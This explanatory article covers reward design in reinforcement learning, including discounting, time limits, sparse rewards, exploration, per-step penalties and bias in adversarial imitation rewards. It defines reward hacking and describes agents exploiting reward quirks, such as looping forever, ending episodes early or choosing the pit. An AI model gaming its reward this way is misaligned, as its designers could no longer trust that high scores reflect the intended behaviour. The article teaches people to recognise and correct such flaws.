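# Reward design in reinforcement learning: how sparse and per-step rewards shape what agents learn

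## How an agent learns from rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. Researchers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and large language models. The designer writes a rule that gives a numerical reward after each action, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program's behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. These rewards are the program's only guide, since nobody shows it the correct action. Choosing the rule is called reward design. This is difficult because the algorithm responds only to the numbers, so two rules that seem to describe the same task accurately can train very different behaviour.

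### States, actions and returns

The *agent* is the program that learns. The *environment* is everything the agent cannot change at will, including the computation of its rewards. At each step, the agent receives the *state*, a description of the present situation, and picks an *action*. The environment then returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. The *reward function* is the rule that produces this number, and the *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Training changes the policy but not the reward function. An *episode* is one run of the task, from a start state to an end. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, requires the state to contain everything about the past that affects the future.

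Take a corridor of seven cells, with a pit at one end and a goal at the other.

| Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pit | | start | | | | goal |

On each step, the agent moves one cell left or right. Moving into the goal gives a reward of +1, and moving into the pit gives −1. Either move ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of 0.

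Training maximises the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Designers usually discount later rewards, which gives

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the first step, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. When outcomes depend partly on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over many runs. Four behaviours in the corridor compare as follows.

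| Path from the start | Steps | Return with γ = 0.9 | Return with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 4 | 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729 | 1 |
| One step left, then to the goal | 6 | 0.9⁵ × 1 = 0.590 | 1 |
| Straight into the pit | 2 | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 | −1 |
| Back and forth between cells 2 and 3 for ever | no end | 0 | 0 |

The rewards in the corridor don't depend on speed, so without discounting the detour is worth as much as the direct route. A discount factor γ below 1 makes the direct route worth more. Choosing γ is therefore part of defining the task, though designers often treat it as a technical setting. Discounting also keeps the total finite when rewards continue forever. A reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

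### How reward information spreads backwards

The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. If the agent always moves right, cell 5 has a value of 1, cell 4 a value of 0.9, cell 3 a value of 0.81 and the start a value of 0.729. The agent does not have these numbers when training begins and has to estimate them from experience. A common method corrects the estimate V(s) after every single step:

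new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The agent has moved from state s to state s′ and received the reward r. The sum r + γV(s′) is the *target*, and the step size α sets how far the old estimate, V(s), moves towards it. Researchers call this update *bootstrapping* because the target contains another estimate, V(s′).

Suppose that all estimates start at zero, α is 0.5, and the agent walks straight to the goal. The first three moves give no reward and lead to cells with an estimate of zero, so no estimate changes. The last move gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the target for cell 5 is 1 and its estimate rises halfway, from 0 to 0.5. On a second walk to the goal, the move from cell 4 to cell 5 still gives no reward, but cell 5 now has an estimate of 0.5. The target for cell 4 is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and its estimate rises from 0 to 0.225.

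| After successful run | Cell 2 (start) | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| In the limit | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The start cell's estimate first changes on the fourth success because it takes one successful run for each step between the start and the reward. Other methods shorten this delay. A Monte Carlo method, for example, uses the episode's actual return as the target, which would raise the start cell's estimate to about 0.365 after one success. However, with this method the agent learns nothing until the episode ends, and each target reflects all the randomness of a single run.

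Algorithms differ in how they use value estimates to choose actions. Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms still in use, keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another, because it learns only about actions it takes. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used later method, adjusts the probabilities in the policy directly. It makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the value estimate, and less likely if it turned out worse. Both methods depend on the agent encountering a reward. If the estimates start at zero, every target in the corridor stays at zero until a run reaches the goal or the pit.

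### What an ended episode pays

In the corridor, the agent receives no reward after it reaches the goal or the pit. An *absorbing state* represents this mathematically. The agent enters this imagined state when the episode ends, never leaves it, and receives zero reward at every further step. This allows one formula for the return to cover both tasks that end and tasks that go on forever.

The zero is a choice. Suppose that the absorbing state paid a constant c on every step instead. The last step of an episode would then be worth

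r + γc/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and c = −0.2, the second term is −1.8, so a move into the goal is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Pacing between cells 2 and 3 forever is still worth 0, so the best policy is now never to finish. Only the reward after the end has changed. The best policy depends on how the rewards the agent gives up by ending compare with those it gets afterwards, which is also why a fixed reward or penalty on every step can change what an agent learns.

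Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, observed that many algorithms implicitly assign zero reward after an episode ends. They studied imitation learning in which the reward comes from a classifier trained to tell an expert's actions from the agent's. One common form of this reward is always positive, so the agent loses future reward by finishing. Another is always negative, so the agent avoids further penalties by finishing early. Their algorithm also learned a reward for the absorbing state, so that ending an episode could count as good or bad depending on what the expert had done. They also tried inserting the formula above directly, but training was much less stable than when the value estimates incorporated the extra reward step by step.

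### Real endings and time limits

Designers also cap the length of training runs, so a run can stop before the agent has succeeded or failed. This *time limit* keeps the agent from wandering indefinitely, and frequent restarts expose it to a wider range of situations. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) explained in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that whether such a stop should count as an ending depends on the task.

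Some tasks have a time limit built in, such as a game with a clock. The agent then needs the remaining time as part of its state, because the best action can depend on it. Pardo and colleagues gave a minimal example with two states. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It cannot leave the second state, where it receives a reward of −1 on every further step. The best policy is to stay until the last step and then jump, but an agent that cannot observe the remaining time cannot learn this policy if episodes last longer than one step.

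In other tasks the limit is only a convenience of training, and the designer wants behaviour that would go on working without it. The update should then treat a cut-off run as unfinished:

- at a real ending, the target is r;
- on every other step, including one at which the time limit strikes, the target is r + γV(s′).

Suppose that training runs in the corridor begin in various cells and stop after three steps, and that the value estimates are already correct. A run from cell 2 stops in cell 5, one move short of the goal. The correct target for cell 4 is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so its estimate doesn't change. A program that mistakes the cut-off for a real ending uses a target of 0 and, with α = 0.5, halves the estimate to 0.45, even though the agent moved toward the goal at every step.

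Pardo and colleagues showed how much the handling of time limits can change behaviour. They built a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move gave a reward of -1, standing still gave 0, and runs stopped after three steps. Q-learning produced three different policies from these rewards. The standard agent, which could not observe the remaining time and treated the time limit as a real ending, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was more than three steps away. An agent that could observe the remaining time went for the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stood still. An agent whose updates treated the time limit as an interruption rather than an ending headed for the goal worth 50.

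The same effect appeared in simulated robots. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, agents whose state included the remaining time learned to throw themselves forward and fall at the end of a run to gain a little more distance. This strategy suits a 300-step run but is useless for a robot that has to keep going. When training treated runs cut off by the time limit as unfinished, an agent trained on runs of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later tested the same correction on simulated walkers with a default limit of 1,000 steps. It improved results significantly, especially for the four-legged Ant and for HalfCheetah, whose runs reach the limit more readily.

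Many programmers still missed the distinction, partly because Gym, for years the standard library of practice environments, returned the same signal, "done", for both kinds of stop. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022 the maintainers checked the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and found that only one handled time limits correctly. Four tutorials are a small sample, but they were the ones beginners were most likely to copy. Since version 0.26, the library has returned two signals, "terminated" for a real ending and "truncated" for a cut-off, and Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* shows the wrong and right updates side by side. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the correction as standard practice for algorithms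 that learn from stored experience. Results from older code deserve more caution, since an odd policy may come from the handling of time limits and not from the reward function.

### What the designer wants, what the reward pays, what the agent does

When a trained agent misbehaves, it is easy to confuse the designer's intent, the reward as written, and the behaviour that training produces. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of the AI company DeepMind distinguished them in the first post of the company's safety research blog, which Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. According to Analytics India Magazine, their ideal specification is the designer's "wishes", the design specification is the "blueprint" from which engineers build the system, and the revealed specification is the "behaviour".

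Suppose the designer of the corridor task also wants the agent not to scrape the walls. None of the rewards depends on the walls, so a clean run and a scraping run both return 0.729, and if scraping saved a step, training would favour it. The reward then fails to capture what the designer wants, and a better learning algorithm only makes the problem worse. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores highly on the reward as written but doesn't do what the designer intended.

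The other gap is between the reward and the behaviour. Suppose the agent falls into the pit a few times early in training, learns to avoid cell 1, and has never reached the goal. It paces between cells 2 and 3 for a return of 0, which is better than any other outcome it has met. The direct route would return 0.729, so the written reward matches what the designer wants, and the learning has failed. Someone watching the agent pace could not tell whether the reward or the learning was at fault, but could find out by comparing returns. A hacking agent gets a high return under the written reward, while a stuck agent gets a low one.

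When an agent gets stuck, designers often change the form of the reward. The corridor's reward is a *sparse reward*, which differs from its usual value on only a few transitions, typically at success. A *dense reward* varies from step to step and so gives frequent guidance, for instance by depending on the agent's distance from the goal at each step. *Reward shaping* adds rewards to those that define the task in order to speed up learning. Most such additions can change which policy is best, but potential-based shaping provably does not.

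## Rewards given only for success

A designer who can recognise success can write a goal-only reward. For example, a robot learning to pick up a cup gets 1 when its gripper holds the cup and 0 on every other step. The designer doesn't need to know how to solve the task, and the agent is free to find a solution that nobody planned. But learning is slow for two reasons. First, the agent has to reach the goal at least once before its rewards differ (the *exploration problem*). Second, after a success, it has to work out which of its earlier actions led to the reward (the *credit-assignment problem*).

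### Finding the goal by chance

An agent that moves at random from cell 2 of the corridor reaches the goal before the pit in one run out of three. The task becomes much harder if a mistake undoes all progress. Suppose the pit is gone and every move to the left returns the agent to the start, as a wrong digit resets some combination locks. The agent now needs four correct moves in a row. If each step offers A actions and only one is correct, a random attempt at k steps succeeds with probability (1/A)ᵏ. With two actions, the first success takes 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2 moves on average.

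| Correct moves needed | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Average moves to first success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 30 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 2,097,150 |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 2.15 billion |

With four actions instead of two, ten correct moves are already as unlikely as twenty are here.

Many practical programs still rely on chance. In Q-learning, for example, the agent occasionally departs from the best-looking action, usually by choosing at random, a rule known as *ε-greedy* exploration. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) noted that practical systems with neural networks often use random exploration, even though theory predicts that it takes exponentially long in the worst case. It can work where random behaviour often leads to a reward, as in the original corridor.

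### Working out which actions mattered

One-step updates carry a reward back by only one cell per success, so the agent learns only the last move of the 20-step lock from its first success. It then has to find 19 moves by chance, then 18, and so on. By the time the reward reaches the start, the agent has made about 4.2 million moves. It made half of them to reach the first success, so exploration is the larger problem here.

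Credit assignment matters more when successes are common but episodes are long or depend on luck. In the original corridor, an agent can step left, turn round and still reach the goal. A Monte Carlo update also raises the estimate for the step to the left, because a reward followed it. Only a comparison with direct runs shows that the step was wasted. In a long episode with many random events, one action changes the return far less than luck does, so the agent needs many runs to detect its effect.

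### How a penalty on every action directs the search

Earlier researchers had concluded that an agent without prior knowledge needs at least exponentially many steps on some goal-reaching tasks, even if nothing in them depends on chance. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that these tasks become tractable with a small change, either penalising the agent for each action or changing the initial values of its estimates.

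The four-step lock shows why. In this example, a Q-learning agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, and all estimates start at zero. Because α and γ are both 1, each new estimate is the reward plus the best estimate in the next cell. With a goal-only reward, no estimate changes before the first success, so moves the agent has tried have the same estimate as moves it hasn't, and it wanders at random.

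Now let every action cost 1, and suppose that the agent always picks the wrong move, left, when two estimates are equal.

| Move | Cell | Action | New estimate for that action | Next cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (start) | left | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | right | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | left | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | left | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | right | −1 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | right | −1 | 4 |

After the first move, left has an estimate of −1 in the start cell and right still has 0, so the agent tries right. The same thing happens in cell 3. Each attempt lowers an action's estimate below that of the untried alternative, and repeated visits to a familiar area lower its estimates until the agent leaves. The agent reaches the goal on move 16. When the goal requires ten correct moves, the agent needs 90 moves, even though it breaks every tie by choosing the wrong action, while a random agent needs 2,046 on average.

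Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993), set out the conditions for this result:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe which one it is in;
- each action always has the same effect, and the environment doesn't change over time;
- the agent can get from every state to every other state, which rules out inescapable pits;
- all estimates start at zero, every action costs 1, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate.

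With n states, the agent then reaches a goal for the first time within O(n³) steps, so the worst case grows no faster than the cube of n. The agent may still need many more runs to learn the shortest route.

No algorithm that starts without knowledge of the environment has a worst case that grows more slowly than n³ across all such tasks, where n is the number of states. Koenig and Simmons showed this with a chain in which each state has one action that leads forward and one that leads back to each earlier state. An unlucky agent tries all the backward actions first and has to walk forward again after each one, which takes at least (n³ − n)/6 steps in total, or 1,540 for a chain of 21 states.

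An agent can still do better on some tasks by keeping a map of where each action led. In one example with 101 states, Q-learning can need 62,475 steps to find the goal. An agent that uses its map to take the shortest known path to the next untried action needs at most 3,974.

Changing the initial estimates works by the same mechanism as the penalty. *Reward function and initial values* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2006) compares the initial estimate with r/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the ordinary reward r forever. If the initial estimate is higher, tried actions look worse than untried ones and the agent explores systematically. If it is lower, tried actions look better and the agent goes round in circles. If the two are equal, the agent moves at random, as happens with a goal-only reward and initial estimates of zero. A penalty of 1 with γ = 0.9 lowers r/(1 − γ) to −10, so the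 same zero estimates produce systematic exploration.

However, optimistic estimates can also keep an agent exploring after it has found the goal. Matignon and colleagues tested them in a 20 × 20 maze where moves did not always have the intended result. Agents with high initial estimates discovered the goal sooner than agents that started at zero, but they kept exploring afterwards and so took more steps to reach it in later trials.

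### Where the guarantee ends

The proof requires actions with fixed effects. If the effects are random, an unlucky outcome can push the estimate for the best action below the others, and an agent that always follows its estimates may never try that action again. Lim and DeJong tested this in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning* (2005), using a chain with a goal worth 10 at one end and an easier goal worth 1 at the other. Agents with low initial estimates soon settled on the easier goal, even though they took a random action one time in ten. Purely random exploration did better, and high initial estimates reduced the learning time exponentially.

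Other algorithms have polynomial guarantees for tasks that involve chance, but these guarantees are a poor guide to speed in practice. On a simpler chain, Lim and DeJong found that one of these algorithms, E³, needed many orders of magnitude more steps than Q-learning with purely random actions.

The penalty also has to apply to every action. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to find an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sent the agent back, and it had to remember the path from one attempt to the next. With a reward of 1 for success only, agents with memory succeeded in 14 to 20 per cent of test runs. Adding a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path, which a perfect agent would never incur, reduced success to zero for all six types of network. The agents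 stayed on tiles they knew to be safe until time ran out. Koenig and Simmons's scheme penalises staying in a familiar area as much as exploring, whereas this one did not penalise it at all.

### Why sparsity alone predicts difficulty poorly

Researchers often describe a task as hard because its rewards are sparse. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, argued that this explains too little. They defined *reward density* as the share of all possible transitions that pay more than the base reward, which is normally zero:

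D = (transitions that pay more than the base reward) / (all transitions)

Two 20-step corridors illustrate the problem. Each has 40 transitions, one of which gives a reward, so each has a reward density of 0.025. In the first corridor, a wrong move takes the agent back one cell, or leaves it in place at the start, and a random agent needs 420 moves on average to reach the reward. In the second, a wrong move takes the agent back to the start, and a random agent needs about 2.1 million moves on average.

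Molinghen and Lenaerts ran a similar comparison on a small grid with 101 transitions, three of which led into the goal. They disabled up to four of the others, which raised the density from 0.0297 to 0.0309. An agent exploring at random for 200,000 steps reached the goal less often as a result. This counterexample doesn't establish a general law, because the density barely changed and disabling the transitions also changed the routes to the goal.

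Their main explanation is that some necessary subgoals go unrewarded. A *bottleneck* is a smallest set of transitions that separates the start from the goal, such as the only door between two rooms. If no transition in the bottleneck gives more than the base reward, the task has *zero-incentive dynamics*. The agent must pass through the door to succeed but gets no extra reward for doing so.

One test used a grid game in which four agents have to reach an exit past three coloured lasers. An agent can block a laser of its own colour so that the others can pass, but it dies if it walks into a laser of another colour. Agents earn rewards for collecting gems and reaching the exit, but not for crossing a laser. After 4 million training steps, two algorithms designed to discover subgoals, MASER and HAVEN, did no better than a simpler method without that ability. When the researchers used potential-based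 shaping to add a reward for crossing the lasers, all five algorithms in the comparison learned to finish the game every time.

In a further experiment, on a smaller map with two lasers, Molinghen and Lenaerts delayed the reward for each crossing by zero to four steps. The same events earned the same number of rewards, but agents learned better policies when the rewards came sooner, which illustrates the credit-assignment problem. The researchers concluded that no existing method overcomes zero-incentive dynamics. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, which comes from one family of games and doesn't include agents that earn a bonus for novelty.

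Malegaonkar and colleagues tested such bonuses and also separated two properties that the word "sparse" usually combines. A reward is *structurally sparse* if a simple set of rules can reproduce the expected return without tracking the history that the agent needs to remember. The invisible path needs only one rule, a reward of 1 at the goal, which does not depend on whether the agent remembers the path. A reward is *potentially sparse* if choosing actions by their immediate reward gives a worse policy than choosing them after a suitable potential-based correction. In a second task, the agent had to look at an object near the start and later turn towards its match. The final reward depended on remembering the object, but no immediate reward favoured going to look at it.

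The researchers then changed what they rewarded the agent for on the invisible path. The table gives success rates for RetNet, a type of network that has memory, with and without a novelty bonus called E3B.

| Reward | Without bonus | With E3B |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 16% | 56% |
| Success, with a charge for leaving the path | 0% | 55% |
| Success, plus a reward for progress along the path | 75% | 61% |
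| Success, plus a small reward for re-entering known tiles | 7% | 55% |

The last two rewards have the same density, but rewarding progress taught the agent the path, while rewarding returns to old tiles kept it from finding the goal. The experiments support the distinction between density and content well, with ten training runs behind each figure. The formal theory covers only simplified versions of the tasks, and its main theorem explains only why bonuses made almost no difference in a third task, where the agent had no choice about what it saw.

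### Remedies that leave the task reward alone

A *novelty bonus* rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Simple versions count visits to each state and shrink the bonus with each visit. Others train a neural network to predict something about each state and use its error as the bonus, since the error tends to be smaller for familiar states. E3B sets the bonus by comparing each observation with earlier ones in the same episode. The agent trains on the sum of the task reward and the bonus, so it has a reward to learn from before its first success.

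These bonuses are generally not potential-based, so they can change which policy is best. A bonus for prediction errors can keep an agent watching a screen of random noise, because the noise never becomes predictable. Bonuses also shrink as states become familiar, so the agent's value estimates keep going out of date. *Directed Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) identified this as a source of inefficiency and proposed training a policy that can travel directly to uncertain states instead.

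Novelty bonuses also failed in two ways in the 2026 experiments. E3B reduced RetNet's success when the task already rewarded progress, and it didn't help agents that couldn't remember what they had found. With E3B, the success rate of an agent without memory fell from 6 per cent to almost zero on the invisible path. Even so, researchers still use novelty bonuses. Malegaonkar and colleagues used two, from 2021 and 2022, and with either one RetNet overcame the penalty for leaving the path.

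*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) introduced *hindsight relabelling*, which lets an agent learn from failed attempts. Suppose an agent sets out for cell 6 of the corridor and runs out of time in cell 4. The run earns no reward. The program stores it a second time with cell 4 as the goal and recalculates the rewards, which gives the agent a successful run to learn from. Because the policy takes the goal as an input, practice at reaching cell 4 can help the agent reach cell 6 later.

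The method needs an algorithm that can learn from stored experience and a reward that the program can recalculate for any goal. It suits tasks such as moving an object to a chosen position, and open-source libraries for simulated robotics still offer it. It helps less when the agent must get through a bottleneck that gives no reward. If no run gets past the lasers, relabelling produces successes only for goals on the near side of them.

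A *curriculum* orders training from easy to hard. In the 20-step lock, the designer can start the agent one move from the goal, where half of its random attempts succeed. Once the agent has learned the last move, it starts two moves away and has to discover only one new move. At about two attempts per stage, it learns the whole sequence in around 40 attempts, compared with about a million from the usual start. The designer must be able to place the agent in any state, which is easy in a simulator but often impractical with a real robot.

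*Demonstrations* remove the search for a first success. If someone records one direct run through the original corridor, replaying it four times carries the reward back to the start cell, just as four separate successes would. The agent still learns little about cells the demonstrator never entered, and someone must be able to do the task. Language models in 2025 and 2026 benefit in a similar way from training on large amounts of human text before reinforcement learning begins. They then make some correct attempts, which even a reward for the final answer alone can reinforce.

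## A fixed reward or penalty on every step

Designers often add a constant to the reward on every step, either a small penalty to make the agent hurry or a small bonus to keep it going. A penalty on every action can also speed up the search for a goal, as Koenig and Simmons proved for deterministic environments. However, a constant can change which behaviour is best, depending on how much control the agent has over the length of the episode.

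### How a constant changes the return

Suppose that a designer adds a constant c to the reward on every step. If the task never ends, the return of every policy changes by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

All policies gain or lose the same amount, so the best one stays the best. If an episode ends after T steps, the sum stops after T terms, and the return changes by

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes the undiscounted return of a T-step episode by cT. With or without discounting, the change depends on T, so the agent can gain by prolonging the episode if c is a bonus, or by ending it sooner if c is a penalty. If every episode has the same length whatever the agent does, the constant doesn't change which policy is best.

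In the same seven-cell corridor, a goal worth +1 is four steps from the start and a pit worth −1 is two steps away, with γ = 0.9. The table shows the return of four behaviours under different per-step constants.

| Path from the start | Steps | No constant | +0.2 per step | −0.2 per step | −2 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 4 | 0.729 | 1.417 | 0.041 | −6.149 |
| One step left, then to the goal | 6 | 0.590 | 1.528 | −0.347 | −8.781 |
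| Straight into the pit | 2 | −0.9 | −0.52 | −1.28 | −4.7 |
| Back and forth for ever | no end | 0 | 2 | −2 | −20 |
| Best of the four | | goal | pacing | goal | pit |

With a bonus of 0.2 per step, the agent does best by never finishing. From the cell next to the goal, finishing is worth 1 + c and pacing forever is worth 10c, where c is the bonus, so pacing is better once c exceeds 1/9. A penalty of 0.2 per step leaves the direct route best and increases its advantage over the detour, which is usually what the designer wants. But if the penalty rises above about 1.06, the pit becomes a better choice than the goal from the starting cell because it is two steps closer.

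A designer can cancel the effect by adding c/(1 − γ) instead of c to the reward on the final step. The first T − 1 steps then add c(1 − γᵀ⁻¹)/(1 − γ) to the return, and the final step adds γᵀ⁻¹c/(1 − γ). These sum to c/(1 − γ) for any T, the same total as if the agent kept receiving the bonus forever in the absorbing state. With the bonus of 0.2, the reward on the final step increases by 2 instead of 0.2. The returns become 2.729 for the direct route, 1.1 for the pit and 2 for pacing, each exactly 2 higher than without the bonus.

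This final reward has to follow every real ending, including the pit. If it followed only the goal, it would act as an extra reward for success. Without discounting, no finite final reward can cancel the effect of the per-step one in an endless task, but if episodes last at most H steps, the designer can add c for each unused step. A designer who added the penalty to make the agent hurry won't want to cancel it completely, since that would remove the incentive it was meant to create.

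### When failing is the cheapest way out

Consider a reward of +10 for the goal, −1 for the pit and −0.1 for each step. The numbers look sensible, since success earns ten times what failure costs and a single step costs almost nothing. Suppose that a search takes 100 steps, finds the goal with probability p, and otherwise ends with no further reward. Without discounting, and ignoring the few steps to the pit, the expected returns are

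searching: 10p − 100 × 0.1 = 10p − 10

entering the pit: −1

Searching is better than going straight into the pit only if p, the probability of finding the goal, is above 0.9. An agent that finds the goal in four runs out of five averages a return of −2, so it would do better by going straight into the pit. The required success rate is very sensitive to the step penalty.

| Penalty per step | Cost of 100 steps | Success rate at which searching matches the pit |
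|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.02 | 2 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.11 | 11 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 20 | none, the pit always wins |

Training makes the problem worse because an untrained agent rarely succeeds. If its early searches find the goal 5 per cent of the time, their average return is −9.5, and the agent learns to enter the pit. It then stops searching and can't improve, even if practice would have let it reach the goal in 20 steps for a return of 8.

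One fix is to penalize the agent for the unused steps when it fails. Falling into the pit at the start then brings a total penalty of 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11, which is worse than the penalty of 10 for using every step without finding the goal. If the designer doesn't penalize unused steps after a success, the agent still gains by reaching the goal quickly.

### Traps and discounting

Some failures don't end the episode. A robot that slides down a steep slope may be stuck there while the penalty continues. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, studied such traps, including slopes for outdoor robots and staircases for indoor ones. They assumed that reaching the goal matters most and travel time second. They showed that if some plan is certain to reach the goal, an undiscounted penalty on every action guarantees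 that the best plan will reach it too. With discounting, neither an action penalty nor a reward at the goal guarantees this.

Suppose a robot can take a safe route of 100 steps or a 10-step shortcut where it has a 50 per cent chance of being trapped forever. The table compares the expected returns of the two routes.

| Reward | Certain route | Shortcut | Better return |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 at the goal, γ = 0.99 | 0.370 | 0.457 | shortcut |
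| −1 per step, γ = 0.99 | −63.4 | −54.8 | shortcut |
| −1 per step, no discounting | −100 | −∞ | certain route |

With γ = 0.99, an endless series of −1s adds up to only −100. Being trapped forever is therefore not much worse than taking the certain route, which has a return of −63.4, while a successful shortcut has a return of −9.6. Without discounting, being trapped forever has a return of negative infinity, so no amount of time saved can justify the risk.

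The two discounted rewards always rank plans the same way. For a run that reaches the goal after T steps, the discounted penalty adds up to −100 + 100γᵀ, and the discounted goal reward is γᵀ⁻¹. A trapped run gets −100 from the penalty and 0 from the goal reward. Both rewards therefore rank plans by the average of γᵀ, counting a trapped run as zero. Switching from one to the other may speed up learning, but the best plan stays the same and so is no safer.

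Koenig and Liu interpreted discounting as optimism in the face of uncertainty. A discounted agent has what economists call a *convex exponential utility function*, so it may prefer a gamble to a guaranteed alternative that is better on average. Suppose a route takes either 10 or 100 steps with equal probability, for an average of 55. With γ = 0.99, this route has the same value as one that always takes about 45 steps, so the agent would choose it over one that always takes 50. This problem doesn't arise in deterministic environments.

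A higher discount factor helps but doesn't always solve the problem. In the example with the trap, the certain route becomes better once γ exceeds about 0.992. If the risk of being trapped were 1 per cent instead of 50, γ would have to exceed about 0.9999. Koenig and Liu also proposed the Selective State-Deletion Method, which eliminates the problem when used with standard planning programs.

The guarantee for the undiscounted penalty holds only if some plan is certain to reach the goal. If every plan carries a risk of getting trapped, they all have a return of −∞, so the penalty can't be used to rank them. Freire and Delgado's *GUBS* addresses how to compare plans in this situation. One existing method, which the paper calls the dual criterion, ranks plans by their probability of reaching the goal and uses cost only to break ties.

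The penalty must also continue while the robot is trapped. If a fall down the stairs ends the episode, the total penalty is 10 for the shortcut, whether or not it succeeds, and 100 for the certain route. An undiscounted penalty then favours the shortcut even more strongly than a discounted one did.

### Constants hidden in learned rewards

A reward can contain a constant that nobody chose. This happens in adversarial imitation learning, where the reward depends on D, a classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. The best-known algorithm of this kind, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), commonly uses one of two formulas:

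- −log(1 − D), which is never negative;
- log D, which is never positive.

If an untrained classifier outputs D = 0.5 for every step, the agent receives a constant reward of +0.69 or −0.69. Kostrikov and colleagues tested the positive reward on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. They fixed the classifier at 0.5 and gave the agent no demonstrations. The agent still learned to stay upright, because longer episodes earned more reward. Its return under the task's true reward was around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's and higher than that of a program trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an imitation algorithm has learned anything from the expert.

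The positive formula fails when the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues explained this with three states, called 1, 2 and goal. The expert moves from 1 to 2 and then to the goal. The agent can instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. The expert never moves backwards, so the classifier gives that move a reward close to zero. If a is the reward for moving from 1 to 2 and b the reward for moving from 2 to the goal, the returns are

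expert: a + γb

one loop: a + γ²a + γ³b

The expert's path has the higher return only if a is less than b(1 − γ²)/γ, which is about 2 per cent of b when γ = 0.99. But a is much larger than that when the agent makes one loop and the classifier is ideal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so D is 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. With these values, the formula makes a about 63 per cent of b, so looping has the higher return.

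In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) analyzed a similar case, in which a perfect classifier gives a reward of R for each expert action and nothing for any other. One step from the end, the agent can finish and receive R, or alternate forever between useless and expert actions for a discounted return of γR/(1 − γ²). Looping is at least as good as finishing whenever γ is 0.618 or more, which includes practically every discount factor in use.

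The negative formula favours early endings instead. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but it has the same bias at the beginning of training. The agent's first attempts are easy to tell from the expert's, so D is small and the reward is mostly negative. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents then often learned to finish early rather than imitate the expert.

Their repair, a learned reward for the absorbing state, works like the neutral end reward but doesn't require the designer to know the constant. They tested it on a simulated Kuka robot arm with three blocks. In one task the arm had to reach a chosen block as quickly as possible, and in a second it had to push one block next to another. People provided 600 demonstrations using a virtual-reality headset. The agent failed completely when it used the positive formula without the repair, but with the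 repair it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turns the three-state example into two diagnostic tests. The agent can alternate between two states until ten steps have passed, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the best policy is to stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy is to leave. An imitation algorithm, which sees only an expert's behaviour, should be able to learn both policies.

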